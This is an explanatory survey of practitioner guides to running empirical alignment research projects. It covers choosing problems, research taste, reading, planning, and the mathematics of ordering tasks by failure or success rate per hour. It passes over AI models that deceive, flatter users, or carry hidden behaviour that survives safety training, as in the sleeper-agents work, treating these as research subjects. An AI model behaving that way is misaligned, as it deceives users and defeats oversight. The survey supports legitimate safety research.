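# Practitioner guides to running empirical alignment research projects

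## What are the guides, and what kind of research are they written for?

Empirical alignment research runs experiments on AI models to learn whether, and how, people can make them behave as intended. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes it from conceptual work, which tries to clarify the aim and how to measure it, and from direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. Since 2018, a few experienced researchers have published guides to running empirical alignment projects or similar ones. The guides are mostly informal blog posts and essays, with advice on what to try first, how fast to work, when to drop an idea and when to write one up. The researchers work in different areas of the field, and knowing what kind of experiment each had in mind helps explain some of their disagreements.

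A typical project takes a known fault in a model and tries to train it out. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In that study, an AI agent starts each attempt with a training method and some data, trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, then uses public test sets to check whether the fault has become rarer and whether the model has kept its general ability. A human researcher would repeat the same steps.

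Other projects leave the model as it is and try to find out how it works. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote one of the guides, gives the example of asking whether a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. One way to test this is to copy the model's internal activity at that marker from one conversation into another and see whether the reply suits the first conversation.

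### The basic tools

Nearly all of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The quickest way for a researcher to experiment with one is prompting, which means writing an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and reading the reply. Prompting doesn't change the model, and a trial takes seconds.

Best-of-N sampling costs a little more. The researcher draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that a scorer (often another language model) ranks highest. If one answer in twenty is good and the scorer always recognises it, the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − 0.95^N, which is about 34% for N = 8 and over 99% for N = 100. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, rates an N of 8 as "alright" and 100 as "great". Real scorers make mistakes, and a large N will turn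 up bad answers that the scorer ranks highly. This is useful because it exposes a bad scoring rule before anyone spends money training a model to satisfy it.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that outputs like the examples become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scorer is trained on people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Perez regards reinforcement learning as generally a last resort, because the experiments take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code.

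Interpretability is the study of a model's internals, meaning its weights and the numbers, called activations, that it computes while processing text. Mechanistic interpretability, Nanda's field, tries to explain a model's behaviour from those internals. In a common experiment, researchers record activations on a few hundred sentences and train a very small classifier, called a probe, to test whether the activations carry some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. The large model needs no retraining, so the experiment can produce a result within minutes.

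### The guides and their authors

The two oldest guides are about research in general, or machine learning in general, and people in alignment adopted them later. Steinhardt (2018), *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, is for anyone whose project involves high uncertainty. Most of its examples come from mathematics and machine learning, such as a proof that depends on several intermediate results or a dataset that may turn out to be unusable. The essay treats a project as a series of actions that each take an uncertain amount of time and yield an uncertain amount of information, and it is the most mathematical of the guides. Steinhardt reports making little progress for over a year before working this way and finishing a project every four months on average afterwards, though other changes contributed. Steinhardt later became an assistant professor at UC Berkeley with an interest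 in reliable and aligned systems, according to Imbue's podcast page *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*.

*An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) is for up-and-coming machine learning researchers. Schulman wrote it in December 2017 for the OpenAI Fellows programme, after five years of graduate school and two at OpenAI, and posted it in January 2020. Its examples come from reinforcement learning for simulated robots, where the goal of getting a humanoid figure to run led Schulman to TRPO and GAE, and later to PPO, all widely used training methods. The guide does not discuss alignment. Most of it is about choosing problems and the habits that keep a long project moving, with little on how to set up a single experiment.

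Perez's guide is the first of these to deal specifically with alignment experiments on language models. Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, collected tips already given to collaborators, many of whom were new to research. The guide opens with weighted criteria for success, which Perez limits to "highly experimental LLM alignment research, excluding interpretability". Perez names areas such as chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answer) and model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them). The rest of the guide applies more broadly, and Perez offers the workflow to interpretability researchers too, as an example of how to order experiments. The models in the examples, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 65B, are now well out of date, but few of the reasons given for the advice depend on them.

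A companion piece, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025), followed on 20 January 2025. It is written for people who run experiments on language models, particularly those about to start at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. John Hughes, who wrote most of it, was an independent researcher and had been a MATS mentee in 2023. Much of the text is about software, and that part has become outdated fastest. Hughes and Perez found Devin, an AI agent that carries out programming tasks by itself, promising but not yet seamless. By 2026, *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a good working day as one in which an agent runs a whole experiment on a rented machine while its user does something else. The practices in that post come mostly from trial and error with one model, Claude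 Opus 4.8, in the programming tool Claude Code, and the post warns that later models may call for different ones.

Nanda, who has supervised more than twenty papers, wrote *My Research Process* (2025) mainly for mechanistic interpretability, but hopes the advice will apply to any empirical science where results come quickly. It is one of four posts in the sequence *How I Think About My Research Process*, which also covers the stages of a project, research taste (the judgement that guides choices no rule settles) and writing papers. Nanda's view of the field has since changed, and in December 2025 Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems of direct practical use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, recommends starting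 from an outcome that would matter for safety and then finding a proxy task that can be measured today. This advice is much more about choosing a problem than about running the experiments.

*How to win a best paper award* (Carlini, 2026) grew out of questions that colleagues asked at a cryptography conference, where one of Carlini's papers on stealing models' weights had won an award. Carlini spent the first few years of a research career in computer security, before machine learning became important enough to attack, and has since worked on fooling image classifiers, extracting memorised training data and stealing models' weights. The essay is for researchers who want their papers to matter, whether or not they work on alignment, and Carlini cautions that the process is for "my field! yours may differ".

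| Guide | Date | Field | Usual length of one experiment | Experience the author cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2018 | Machine learning and mathematics | No typical figure; the worked examples use tasks of 30 minutes to 12 hours | Little progress for over a year, then a project every four months |
| Schulman | Written 2017, posted 2020 | Machine learning, chiefly reinforcement learning | No figure | Five years of graduate school, two at OpenAI; TRPO, GAE and PPO |
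| Perez | 2024 | Alignment experiments on language models | A day or less while exploring; later overnight, about 16 hours at most | Five years of research; supervision of junior collaborators |
| Hughes and Perez | January 2025 | The same | From short notebook trials to overnight runs | Their own projects and those of Perez's mentees |
| Nanda | From April 2025 | Mechanistic interpretability | Often minutes or seconds | Over 20 papers supervised |
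| Carlini | March 2026 | Security of machine learning | No figure | Several best paper awards; about five papers begun for each one finished |
| *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* | 2026 | Empirical research through AI agents | "A short while", unattended | Trial and error with one model and one tool |

### Why the length of an experiment matters

Nanda defines a feedback loop as the process of getting from an idea for an experiment to its results, and calls it tight when this takes little time. Perez says the first idea that works may be the fifth or the twentieth on a list. If it is the twentieth, and each run takes five minutes plus ten to read the result and set up the next run, a researcher gets there in five hours. If each run takes all night, the search takes four working weeks. Running all twenty at once would be faster only if the researcher could list them in advance,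 which is often impossible because, as Nanda points out, projects tend to start in confusion, and the researcher needs one result to know what to ask next.

Advice that specifies a number of hours only suits experiments of a certain length. Nanda advises beginners in interpretability to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. That is sensible when they can get eight results in that time, but someone whose first run finishes the next morning would abandon every approach before seeing a result. Perez recommends having experiments that take eight hours or more running at least half the time, and concedes that this makes little sense when experiments finish very quickly.

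Mistakes also waste more time when experiments are long. Hughes and Perez recommend code review for long projects because a single bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of runs, whereas a bug in a five-minute experiment usually loses five minutes, provided somebody notices it. Nanda shared their post with mentees but commented underneath that not all of it transfers to interpretability, where the time between experiments is often minutes or even seconds and almost an entire project is often in the quick, rough mode in which Hughes and Perez advise starting. The difference is one of degree, since Perez spends about 75% of the time in that mode.

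A project's field is only a rough guide to how long its experiments take. The training runs of Chen and colleagues took only about half an hour each, while some interpretability projects have to train a model before they can measure anything, a delay that Nanda accepts can't be entirely avoided. Timing a few runs is a better way to decide whose advice to follow than going by the project's field.

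### How the guides circulate, and what they take from each other

The guides spread through a fairly small community. Perez's guide, Nanda's guide and the Hughes and Perez post all appeared on LessWrong or its sister sites, and somebody shared Steinhardt's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with the note that it came "Via Gwern", a well-known independent writer. Training programmes also spread them. The links at the foot of Perez's guide include a MATS curriculum from October 2024 and calls for applications to LASR Labs, another research programme for newcomers, from 2025 and 2026. One of Perez's mentees turned his guide into flashcards. The guides also reach university students. MAIA's *Week 8*, the last session of a course by an AI safety group at MIT, recommends Steinhardt, Schulman, Nanda's post on writing papers and a different piece by Perez. One of its learning goals is "prioritizing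 for information gain", which is close to Steinhardt's central idea.

Several of the guides repeat that idea, but they trace it to Steinhardt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Perez quotes Steinhardt's phrase about reducing uncertainty "at the fastest possible rate" and says that most of the tips revolve around it. Nanda links to the same essay, calls it excellent, and tells readers to rank experiments by information gained per unit of time. Hughes and Perez build on Perez. The later authors do add some evidence, because they used the principle in work on language models and kept it. One reader argued under Perez's post that Steinhardt's approach is hard to apply to this kind of research, since it relies on ruling out whole ideas, and in deep learning a failed attempt seldom rules out anything beyond that attempt.

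Carlini is more independent of the other guides. He gives much the same advice as Steinhardt, to begin with the part most likely to fail, but explains it by comparison with start-up companies. The advice on choosing problems has a second common source, the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues why they were not working on the most important problem in their field. Carlini repeats the question, and Schulman's essay begins by referring readers to Hamming's lecture *You and Your Research*. Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, recommends both Hamming and Schulman.

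## What should be settled before the first experiment?

Before the first experiment, a researcher has to choose a problem, find out what others have done about it, and decide how much of the project to plan. The guides differ on all three, partly because they are meant for different readers.

### Choosing the problem

Carlini calls good taste in problems the most important skill for anyone who wants their research to matter. He thinks a researcher with good taste will eventually write an important paper if they keep writing, but could write a hundred without it and have no effect. Schulman also ranks choosing the right problem above raw technical skill. Perez seems to believe the opposite, since direction gets only 20% of the weight in his criteria for collaborators in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*.

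| Criterion | Weight | Example of doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Discussing an idea one day and reporting the next day whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Finding out why a method fails and fixing it |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Proposing better next steps than the supervisor would have |
| High-level direction | 10% | Working out independently which research directions matter |
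| Communication | 5% | Sharing results that a supervisor can follow without asking many questions |
| Other | 5% | Helping teammates, responding well to feedback |

Much of the conflict arises because Perez has often chosen the project before a junior collaborator joins, so he weighs execution more heavily with juniors. He sets project selection aside as "important but orthogonal" to his advice. The 70% for getting ideas to work quickly therefore covers what someone adds to a project that another person has already judged worth doing. It also covers some of what Carlini means by taste. Both count the ability to predict what will work, Carlini as part of taste and Perez as part of "getting things to work."

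The value of a researcher's output is roughly speed multiplied by judgement in choosing projects, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to improve. Suppose one project in ten is worth 100 units and the rest are worth 1 each (Carlini thinks some papers matter a hundred times more than others). A researcher who picks at random and finishes two projects a year can expect about 22 units a year. Working twice as fast raises that to 44, and doubling the hit rate to one in five raises it to 42. Speed is probably easier for a beginner to improve, because every experiment is practice at implementing ideas, while it takes a whole project to get one lesson in choosing them. Perez recalls being bad at implementing ideas quickly even six months into research, and improving a lot with practice.

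Researchers still disagree about where projects should come from. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, Perez describes two ways of working. He either works top-down, starting from a problem he wants to solve and looking for an approach, or bottom-up, starting from a technique or result that looks promising and working out its use along the way. One small project began when he wondered whether a certain question would reveal if models know they are being tested, and asked some models. After a day of such experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, circulates the document, and uses the comments to decide whether to continue. He thinks alignment researchers underrate the bottom-up approach, and that it works especially well just after a more capable generation of models comes out, when there are many easy things to find.

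One reader objected that this approach leads to mediocre projects that someone else would probably have done anyway. Carlini applies a similar test to his own work, judging a contribution by how many months would have passed before someone else published it. In reply to the reader, Perez said that some promising research agendas had too few people working on them, so a fast team could double the amount of good work on one. He added that his approach is wrong for anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising or already overstaffed. The reader and Perez therefore disagree about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. That's hard to settle for the whole field, but easier for a single topic. Perez recommends a half-hour conversation with any group that seems to be working on the same thing, and says the other group nearly always turns out to have a different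 problem or angle.

Schulman makes a related distinction between idea-driven and goal-driven research, but he recommends the goal-driven kind. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper about doing X and thinks of a way to do X better. In goal-driven research, someone picks a new capability to achieve and solves the problems in the way. He prefers having a goal mainly because researchers all over the world read the same papers and end up with the same ideas. When DeepMind got a program called DQN to play Atari games, many people rushed to improve the method behind it, Q-learning, which learns to estimate how good each action is. Schulman had already found Q-learning unsuitable for getting his simulated humanoid to run, and stayed with policy gradient methods, which adjust the program's behaviour directly and became the basis of TRPO and PPO. But he warns against taking a goal too literally.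 There is usually some uninteresting way to make one particular robot run, so he tried to keep anything specific to running out of the algorithm.

Perez is much less worried about competition. He tells junior researchers that they are almost never really scooped, because so few people in alignment work on the same problem for the same reason. If they are scooped, he considers it a gain, because they can build on the experiments someone else has done. Schulman's warning applies better to a crowded topic, and Perez expected more overlap if the field grew.

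Two writing exercises, each taking a few hours, can help check whether an idea matters and save months of work. Carlini often writes the best possible conclusion to a paper before doing any of the research. If he can't think of anything to say beyond repeating the results, he drops the project. Perez writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, then sends them to people whose judgement he respects. The most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely. He also treats it as a red flag if the first experiment needs a month of preparation, though he allows that an exceptional idea can justify the time.

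Carlini (2024) explains in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* that he adds every possible paper topic to a single text file and skims it when he needs a new project. In most years he thinks one or two of his papers could be great. He writes the others because he finds the important ideas by doing good-enough work.

Beginners can avoid most of this difficulty by taking a problem from someone else. Nanda suggests getting one from a mentor or, for those without a mentor, replicating a paper and extending it. Schulman sees nothing wrong with working on other people's ideas, because ideas are easy to come by and the skill lies in choosing among them and carrying them out. Perez favors starting bottom-up, but thinks it will probably work less well for a junior researcher who has nobody to suggest or check the overall direction.

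### What research taste is and how people learn it

Carlini and Schulman use "taste" mostly for choosing problems, while Nanda applies it to open-ended decisions throughout a project. While exploring, a researcher needs taste to tell an interesting anomaly from a boring one. Later, it helps them design an experiment that separates two explanations and decide which findings to build a paper around.

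Nanda divides research taste into four parts. The first is intuition, the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a dead end. The second is enough technical understanding of the field to explain or overrule that feeling. The third is a sense of which problems matter and what people have already tried, and the fourth is enough conviction to keep going when experiments fail. Nanda is wary of conviction because people generally become confident in their ideas well before the ideas are good. He suggests writing down predictions and comparing them with what happens, and thinks a beginner can benefit from pursuing an exciting idea and watching it fail.

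Research taste is slow to learn mainly because feedback is scarce. Nanda compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months to learn whether the project was a good idea. Someone who finishes three projects a year gets only three such lessons, and each is hard to interpret because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution.

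Nanda's remedy is to learn from a mentor's judgement as well. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student writes down what the mentor will say and why. If the mentor answers differently, the student asks about the reasoning and paraphrases it until the mentor agrees with the summary. Five predictions at each weekly meeting would come to about 250 a year, compared with three finished projects. Perez similarly tells juniors to build a mental model of what their mentor would say about next steps and results.

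Nanda credits Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, with inspiring some of these exercises. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) suggests listing research ideas, having a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the ones where the two still disagree after some thought. Nanda adds that students should write down their own ratings before seeing the mentor's, so that they don't adjust their opinion afterwards. Olah also recommends that researchers watch what happens when someone else tries an idea they have had. Seeing another group publish it can be unpleasant, but the result gives them evidence about whether the idea was good without their having to test it. His other exercises include interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and asking where their own research community has recently been wrong.

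That last exercise matters because matching a mentor's answers only helps if the mentor is right, and studies have tested how well researchers can predict which ideas will succeed. Olah quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, while most of his best work began with ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to be giving advice. He suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start. A mentor's ratings are probably most useful for finding disagreements worth investigating, which is how both Olah and Nanda use them.

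People without a mentor can practise on papers. Nanda suggests reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, then reading on to compare. This is quick, but it gives little practice at recognising bad ideas because published papers are mostly successes. Schulman recommends joining a group that works on similar topics. He thinks important work clusters in a few places because the people there can draw on more expertise, which puts them slightly ahead of everyone else.

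### How much to read

Perez thinks reading papers is generally unimportant because researchers usually learn more from running experiments. He makes exceptions for the start of a new project, for a highly relevant paper that comes out partway through, and for topics with a lot of useful earlier work, such as adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail). At first he would spend a month reading and thinking before he chose a project. Then he decided that much of the literature had little to do with alignment, and he lost faith in reading it. By the time of the interview he thought it depended on the topic, and he recommended spending perhaps a day looking through papers, then going back to experiments if nothing relevant turned up. His interviewer, Mikita Balesni, suggested that reading also becomes more worthwhile as alignment researchers produce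 more to build on, and Perez agreed. His low opinion of reading is therefore probably less justified now than it was in 2024.

A day of reading is easy to justify. A three-month project has about 60 working days, so the day is worth the time if it has a 2% chance of revealing that someone has already done the work. A month of reading, or about 20 working days, would need a one-in-three chance. This estimate leaves out other benefits, such as finding a method or a dataset, but those too are more likely to come from the few closest papers than from the fiftieth.

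Carlini tells researchers to read as much of the literature as they can and then forget it. He recommends forgetting it because a whole field can copy a poor decision from an early, influential paper, and anyone who has seen ten papers use the same approach will tend to assume it is correct. Carlini himself reads most papers only to find out what is new in them, and reads just a few each month from beginning to end. Perez similarly stops at the abstract and first figure of a loosely related paper but reads a directly relevant one in full.

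Carlini's example is his work on membership inference, or working out whether a particular piece of data was used to train a model. He thought the existing attacks were overcomplicated and the field was measuring their success badly, and his paper proposed a simpler method and a different measure that others then adopted. He gives two slightly different accounts of this work. In one, he could correct the field only because he had read everything first. In the other, he looked at the early papers, put their methods out of his mind, developed his own attack after a later paper gave him an idea, and only then read what everyone else was doing. The second account is more specific, and it suggests skimming first, doing the work, and then reading thoroughly in time to write the paper, which is not the order he advises. He admits that this risks spending months reinventing something that already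 exists.

Nanda recommends reading just a few key papers for the first project or two, because deep knowledge of a literature takes a long time to build and comes more easily after some hands-on work. He advises putting very little effort into most papers and a lot into a handful, and uses AI research tools to search for earlier work. Schulman, who is thinking about a whole career, asks for much more reading. He suggests that new researchers split their reading time about equally between textbooks and papers, because a good textbook collects decades of ideas in one notation, while a conference paper usually has one idea. He also wants them to reimplement published methods because the correct results are already known, so they quickly find out whether they have made a mistake, which is rarely possible in original research.

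### How much to plan

Hughes and Perez recommend writing a project plan that covers the motivation, the goals and every experiment the team can think of. They advise asking peers for comments on the plan, setting milestones, and allowing enough time to write the paper, which Perez puts at two to four weeks or more. Before each experiment, they pause to ask what result they expect and whether knowing it would be useful. If a team would do the same thing next whatever the result, it can usually skip the experiment.

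Nanda also recommends writing a plan, with a time estimate for each step, but expects researchers to depart from it constantly. He thinks writing one is useful mainly because people notice what they are unsure about and which steps they don't need. He wouldn't normally spend more than a few hours on it unless a mentor is going to give detailed comments. While exploring, he says, researchers don't need a plan, but they should regularly ask whether they are still learning. In Nanda's experience, junior researchers often get stuck early because they think they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step.

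How much planning is worthwhile depends largely on how long the first result will take. When an experiment takes fifteen minutes, three hours of planning uses the time for twelve experiments, which would probably improve the plan more than further thought. If the first result needs a month of preparation, three hours is only about 2% of that time. Perez often runs a day of small experiments before he writes anything for other people to read. He makes an exception when he is unsure what would be worth showing, because an experiment can't settle that. During the work that led to Anthropic's "sleeper agents" paper, on models with hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of misbehaving model they should build.

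Perez does want junior researchers to commit to a single project at the start. He estimates that a newcomer who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, because meetings, reading and keeping track of the code take up all of that time, while 30 hours leaves about 10 that are useful. On those figures, a 40-hour week gives at least 20 useful hours if spent on one project, but almost none if split between two. More experienced researchers lose less time this way, and Perez himself used the 20% of his time left over from one project to start another, on using language models to write tests for other models.

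## Which part of a project should be tried first?

Most projects have several parts that all have to work, and a researcher can often choose which to start on. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which is mainly about that choice, Steinhardt recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per hour of work. He offers two ways to calculate this, but they give different results for his main example.

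### Easiest first or hardest first

Steinhardt used to do the easy parts first, since he knew how to do them and they were a good warm-up. Then he would hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan. For instance, he might spend a while making sure an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then realise it wasn't flexible enough for realistic uses. The easy work was then mostly wasted, because he usually couldn't replace the hard part and keep the rest.

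Starting with the hardest part avoids this, but people call a task hard both when it is likely to fail, which is a reason to do it early, and when it takes a long time, which is a reason to do it late. In another of his examples, one task is a tricky 12-hour calculation of a kind the researcher has often done before, with a 90% chance of success. The other is new to the researcher and has a 65% chance, but takes only 2 hours. Doing the calculation first takes 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours on average, because the researcher goes on to the second task only if the first succeeds. The other order takes 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours. Even if the calculation had only a 60% chance, making it the riskier task as well as the longer one, starting with it would take 13.2 hours on average. The short task should still go first, because the researcher loses only two hours if it fails.

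### If failure shows only at the end

Steinhardt's main example is closer. An easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher finds out whether a task has worked only on finishing it, the expected times (averages that include the projects that stop early) are:

- easy task first: 30 + 0.9 × 240 = 246 minutes
- hard task first: 240 + 0.4 × 30 = 252 minutes

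So the easy task should go first, but only by a small margin. The hard task would go first if it took 2 hours, or if the easy one had a 95% chance of success.

Steinhardt says this method quickly becomes intractable with more than two tasks, because the researcher has to compare every possible order. Ten tasks can go in over 3.6 million orders. In fact there's a shortcut. Take any two neighbouring tasks, A and B, which take times a and b and succeed with probabilities p and q. Swapping them doesn't affect the tasks before them. It doesn't affect the later tasks either, since the researcher reaches those only if both A and B succeed, and the chance of that is the same in either order. Only the time spent on the pair changes. It is a + pb with A first and b + qa with B first, so A should go first when

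a + pb < b + qa, which rearranges to (1 − p)/a > (1 − q)/b.

Each side of the second inequality is a task's chance of failure divided by the time it takes. If a list isn't sorted from the highest of these scores to the lowest, some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair shortens the expected time. Repeating this sorts the whole list, so the sorted order has the shortest expected time. In Steinhardt's example, the easy task scores 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 per hour and the hard task scores 0.6/4 = 0.15.

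This rule was already decades old in operations research, the mathematical study of how to organise work. In *Time-critical testing and search problems*, Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021) credit it to three authors who found it independently between 1960 and 1969, and prove a more general version with the same swapping argument. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes the factory version, in which a finished item has to pass several inspections and the inspector stops at the first one it fails. A research project whose parts must all work has the same structure, with hours of work in place of the cost of each inspection.

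Agnetis and colleagues also show that running tests at the same time never lowers the expected cost, so the only reason to do it is a deadline. This applies to work that takes the researcher's own hours. If an experiment runs unattended overnight, running two may take the researcher very little extra time.

### If failure can show early

Steinhardt's second method assumes that failure can show before the end of a task, and that the chance of failing in the next minute is the same however long the researcher has already worked on it. A task that takes time t and succeeds with probability p has a failure rate of −ln(p)/t, and the researcher does the tasks with the highest rates first. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, a blog post that restates the method for business readers, gives the rates for the same two tasks as 0.21 per hour for the easy one and 0.23 for the hard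 one, so the hard task should now go first.

The order reverses because an early failure saves the rest of that task's time as well as the time for later tasks. Under the new assumption, the researcher spends an average of 157 minutes on the hard task instead of 240, because more than half of attempts fail, many of them early. The average for the easy task only falls from 30 minutes to about 28. The expected total is then 168.5 minutes with the hard task first and 169.9 with the easy one first.

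Both methods divide a task's chance of failure by the average time a researcher spends on it, counting attempts that stop early. The swapping argument still works if a and b stand for these average times. When failure shows only at the end, the average is the full length of the task. When the chance of failure is constant over time, the average is the total chance of failure, 1 − p, divided by the failure rate, so dividing 1 − p by the average gives the failure rate.

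Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are likely to be somewhat wrong in practice. Which one is closer depends on the task. A researcher who tests a model only after training it learns of a failure at the end, though testing at several points during training would reveal some failures earlier. Someone writing unfamiliar code may hit an obstacle in the first hour. Commoncog's author estimates how long it will take to discover such an obstacle, which in programming is sometimes an hour of reading and sometimes half a day of prototyping. (The author withdrew support for the post in October 2023 because money has more leverage than time in a career, a reason that doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

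The choice of method matters little here, since the wrong order adds six minutes under one assumption and less than two under the other. The order matters a lot for the 12-hour calculation and the 2-hour task, and both methods put the 2-hour task first by a wide margin.

### When any one of several approaches would do

So far every part has had to succeed. Often, though, a researcher has several ways to do the same thing and can stop as soon as one works. The expected time for two alternatives is a + (1 − p)b with A first, because the researcher tries B only if A fails. Swapping the order, as before, shows that A should go first when p/a > q/b. So a researcher should sort necessary parts by the chance of *failure* per hour and alternatives by the chance of *success* per hour, highest first. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of this literature, gives both rules.

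Using the wrong rule can waste hours. Suppose two pieces of work take 5 hours each, and one has a 70% chance of success and the other 20%. If both have to succeed, the researcher should start with the unlikely one, which takes 6 hours on average instead of 8.5. If only one has to succeed, they should start with the likely one, which takes 6.5 hours on average instead of 9. "Do the riskiest thing first" is therefore bad advice for someone choosing between methods.

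The rule for alternatives helps explain why Perez recommends trying prompting first, then best-of-N sampling, then fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning. Suppose prompting takes half an hour and has a 15% chance of being good enough, fine-tuning takes 10 hours and has a 60% chance, and reinforcement learning takes 40 hours and has a 70% chance. Trying them in that order takes an expected 0.5 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.34 × 40 = 22.6 hours. The reverse order takes about 43 hours, even though it starts with the method most likely to work.

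Miranda (2026), a draft post by a researcher who teaches in a Stanford course on computer science research, has an example where it is easy to mix up the two rules. Miranda advises testing first the assumption that would sink the project if it were false, using the cheapest experiment that answers the question. The course's creator, Michael Bernstein, calls this "vectoring". Miranda applies it to a paper on emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. The authors, Miranda among them, suspected that the sudden jumps came from the way people measured the skills. There were three possible causes:

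- The scoring might give no credit for nearly correct answers. Testing this meant changing one step of the evaluation.
- The test sets might be too small to show a weak model's occasional successes. Testing this meant building larger ones, perhaps by hiring speakers of another language to write questions.
- Researchers might have tested too few sizes of model. Testing this meant training more large models, at a cost of at least a million dollars each.

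Miranda accepts that all three explanations mattered, but picks the scoring because it was by far the easiest to test. That's the right choice because the rule for alternatives still applies. If changing the scoring had made no difference, the project could have gone on to either of the other explanations.

The rule for alternatives also works for debugging. Suppose a fine-tuning run has failed because of badly formatted data (40% likely, 10 minutes to check), wrong labels (30%, an hour) or a bad learning rate (30%, two hours). The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the model. The researcher should check the formatting and then, if it's fine, the labels, which takes 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 minutes on average. There's no need to check the learning rate, because it must be the cause if the other two are fine. Ünlüyurt also describes this version, in which exactly one component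 of a broken system is at fault.

Real projects combine both kinds of choice. Joyce (1971), in *Organizations of unsuccessful R&D projects*, treats an applied research project as a set of necessary tasks, each with alternative approaches that may have necessary subtasks. When each task has a few simple alternatives, a researcher can sort the alternatives within each task, work out the task's overall chance of success and average time, and then sort the tasks. Ünlüyurt reports that starting from the innermost groups like this gives the best order for two levels, but can do arbitrarily badly with deeper nesting. For most researchers, poor estimates of the chances and times will be a bigger problem than this limitation.

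### An alignment project worked through

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model has some bad behaviour and that fine-tuning can remove it. The project has three parts, and all three have to work.

| Part | Hours | Chance of success | Chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a full dataset of test conversations | 16 | 90% | 0.006 |
| Check that the behaviour appears at all | 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
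| Find a fine-tuning method that removes it | 10 | 60% | 0.04 |

Sorting by the last column gives the order behaviour, fix, dataset, which has an expected time of 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 11.8 hours. This assumes that the researcher can do the first two parts on a small set of borrowed examples. It may seem more natural to build the dataset first, then look for the behaviour, then try to fix it, but the expected time for that order is 16 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.45 × 10 = 22.3 hours. The other orders fall between these two, except for dataset, fix, behaviour, which takes 26.1 hours.

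The order of the tasks affects how much time the failures take, but not the chance that the whole project succeeds, which is 27% either way. A researcher who attempted one such project after another, dropping each at its first failure, would need about 83 hours per success in the natural order and 44 in the sorted one. This is an improvement by a factor of 1.9, slightly below the 2 to 3 that Steinhardt estimates for sorting tasks by failure rate.

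Sometimes the order is restricted because the researcher needs the dataset to test the behaviour properly or train the fix. Chun (1994), in *Sequential decisions under uncertainty in the R&D project selection problem*, considers this restriction for research projects, along with the case where an alternative disappears if nobody takes it up in time (as might happen with temporary access to a model). Agnetis and colleagues note that the general problem is computationally hard with arbitrary restrictions on the order, but this hardly matters for three parts, since there are only six orders to compare. Here, the restriction means the researcher can't do better than 22.3 hours.

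A pilot avoids this problem. The researcher spends an hour writing a few conversations by hand and trying them on the model. If that settles whether the behaviour exists, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × (16 + 0.9 × 10) = 13.5 hours, so the extra hour saves almost nine hours.

A real pilot could give the wrong answer. Suppose it misses the behaviour in one out of five projects where the behaviour exists. The researcher then drops some good projects, but spends only 11 hours on each, and the average time per success barely changes, from 50 hours to 51. If the pilot instead finds the behaviour in one out of five projects where it doesn't exist, the researcher has to repeat the check on the full dataset, and the time per success rises to 60 hours. So it's worth following up a positive result with a few more handwritten examples before building the dataset. Misses matter much more, though, if the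 researcher has no other equally good project.

### De-risking

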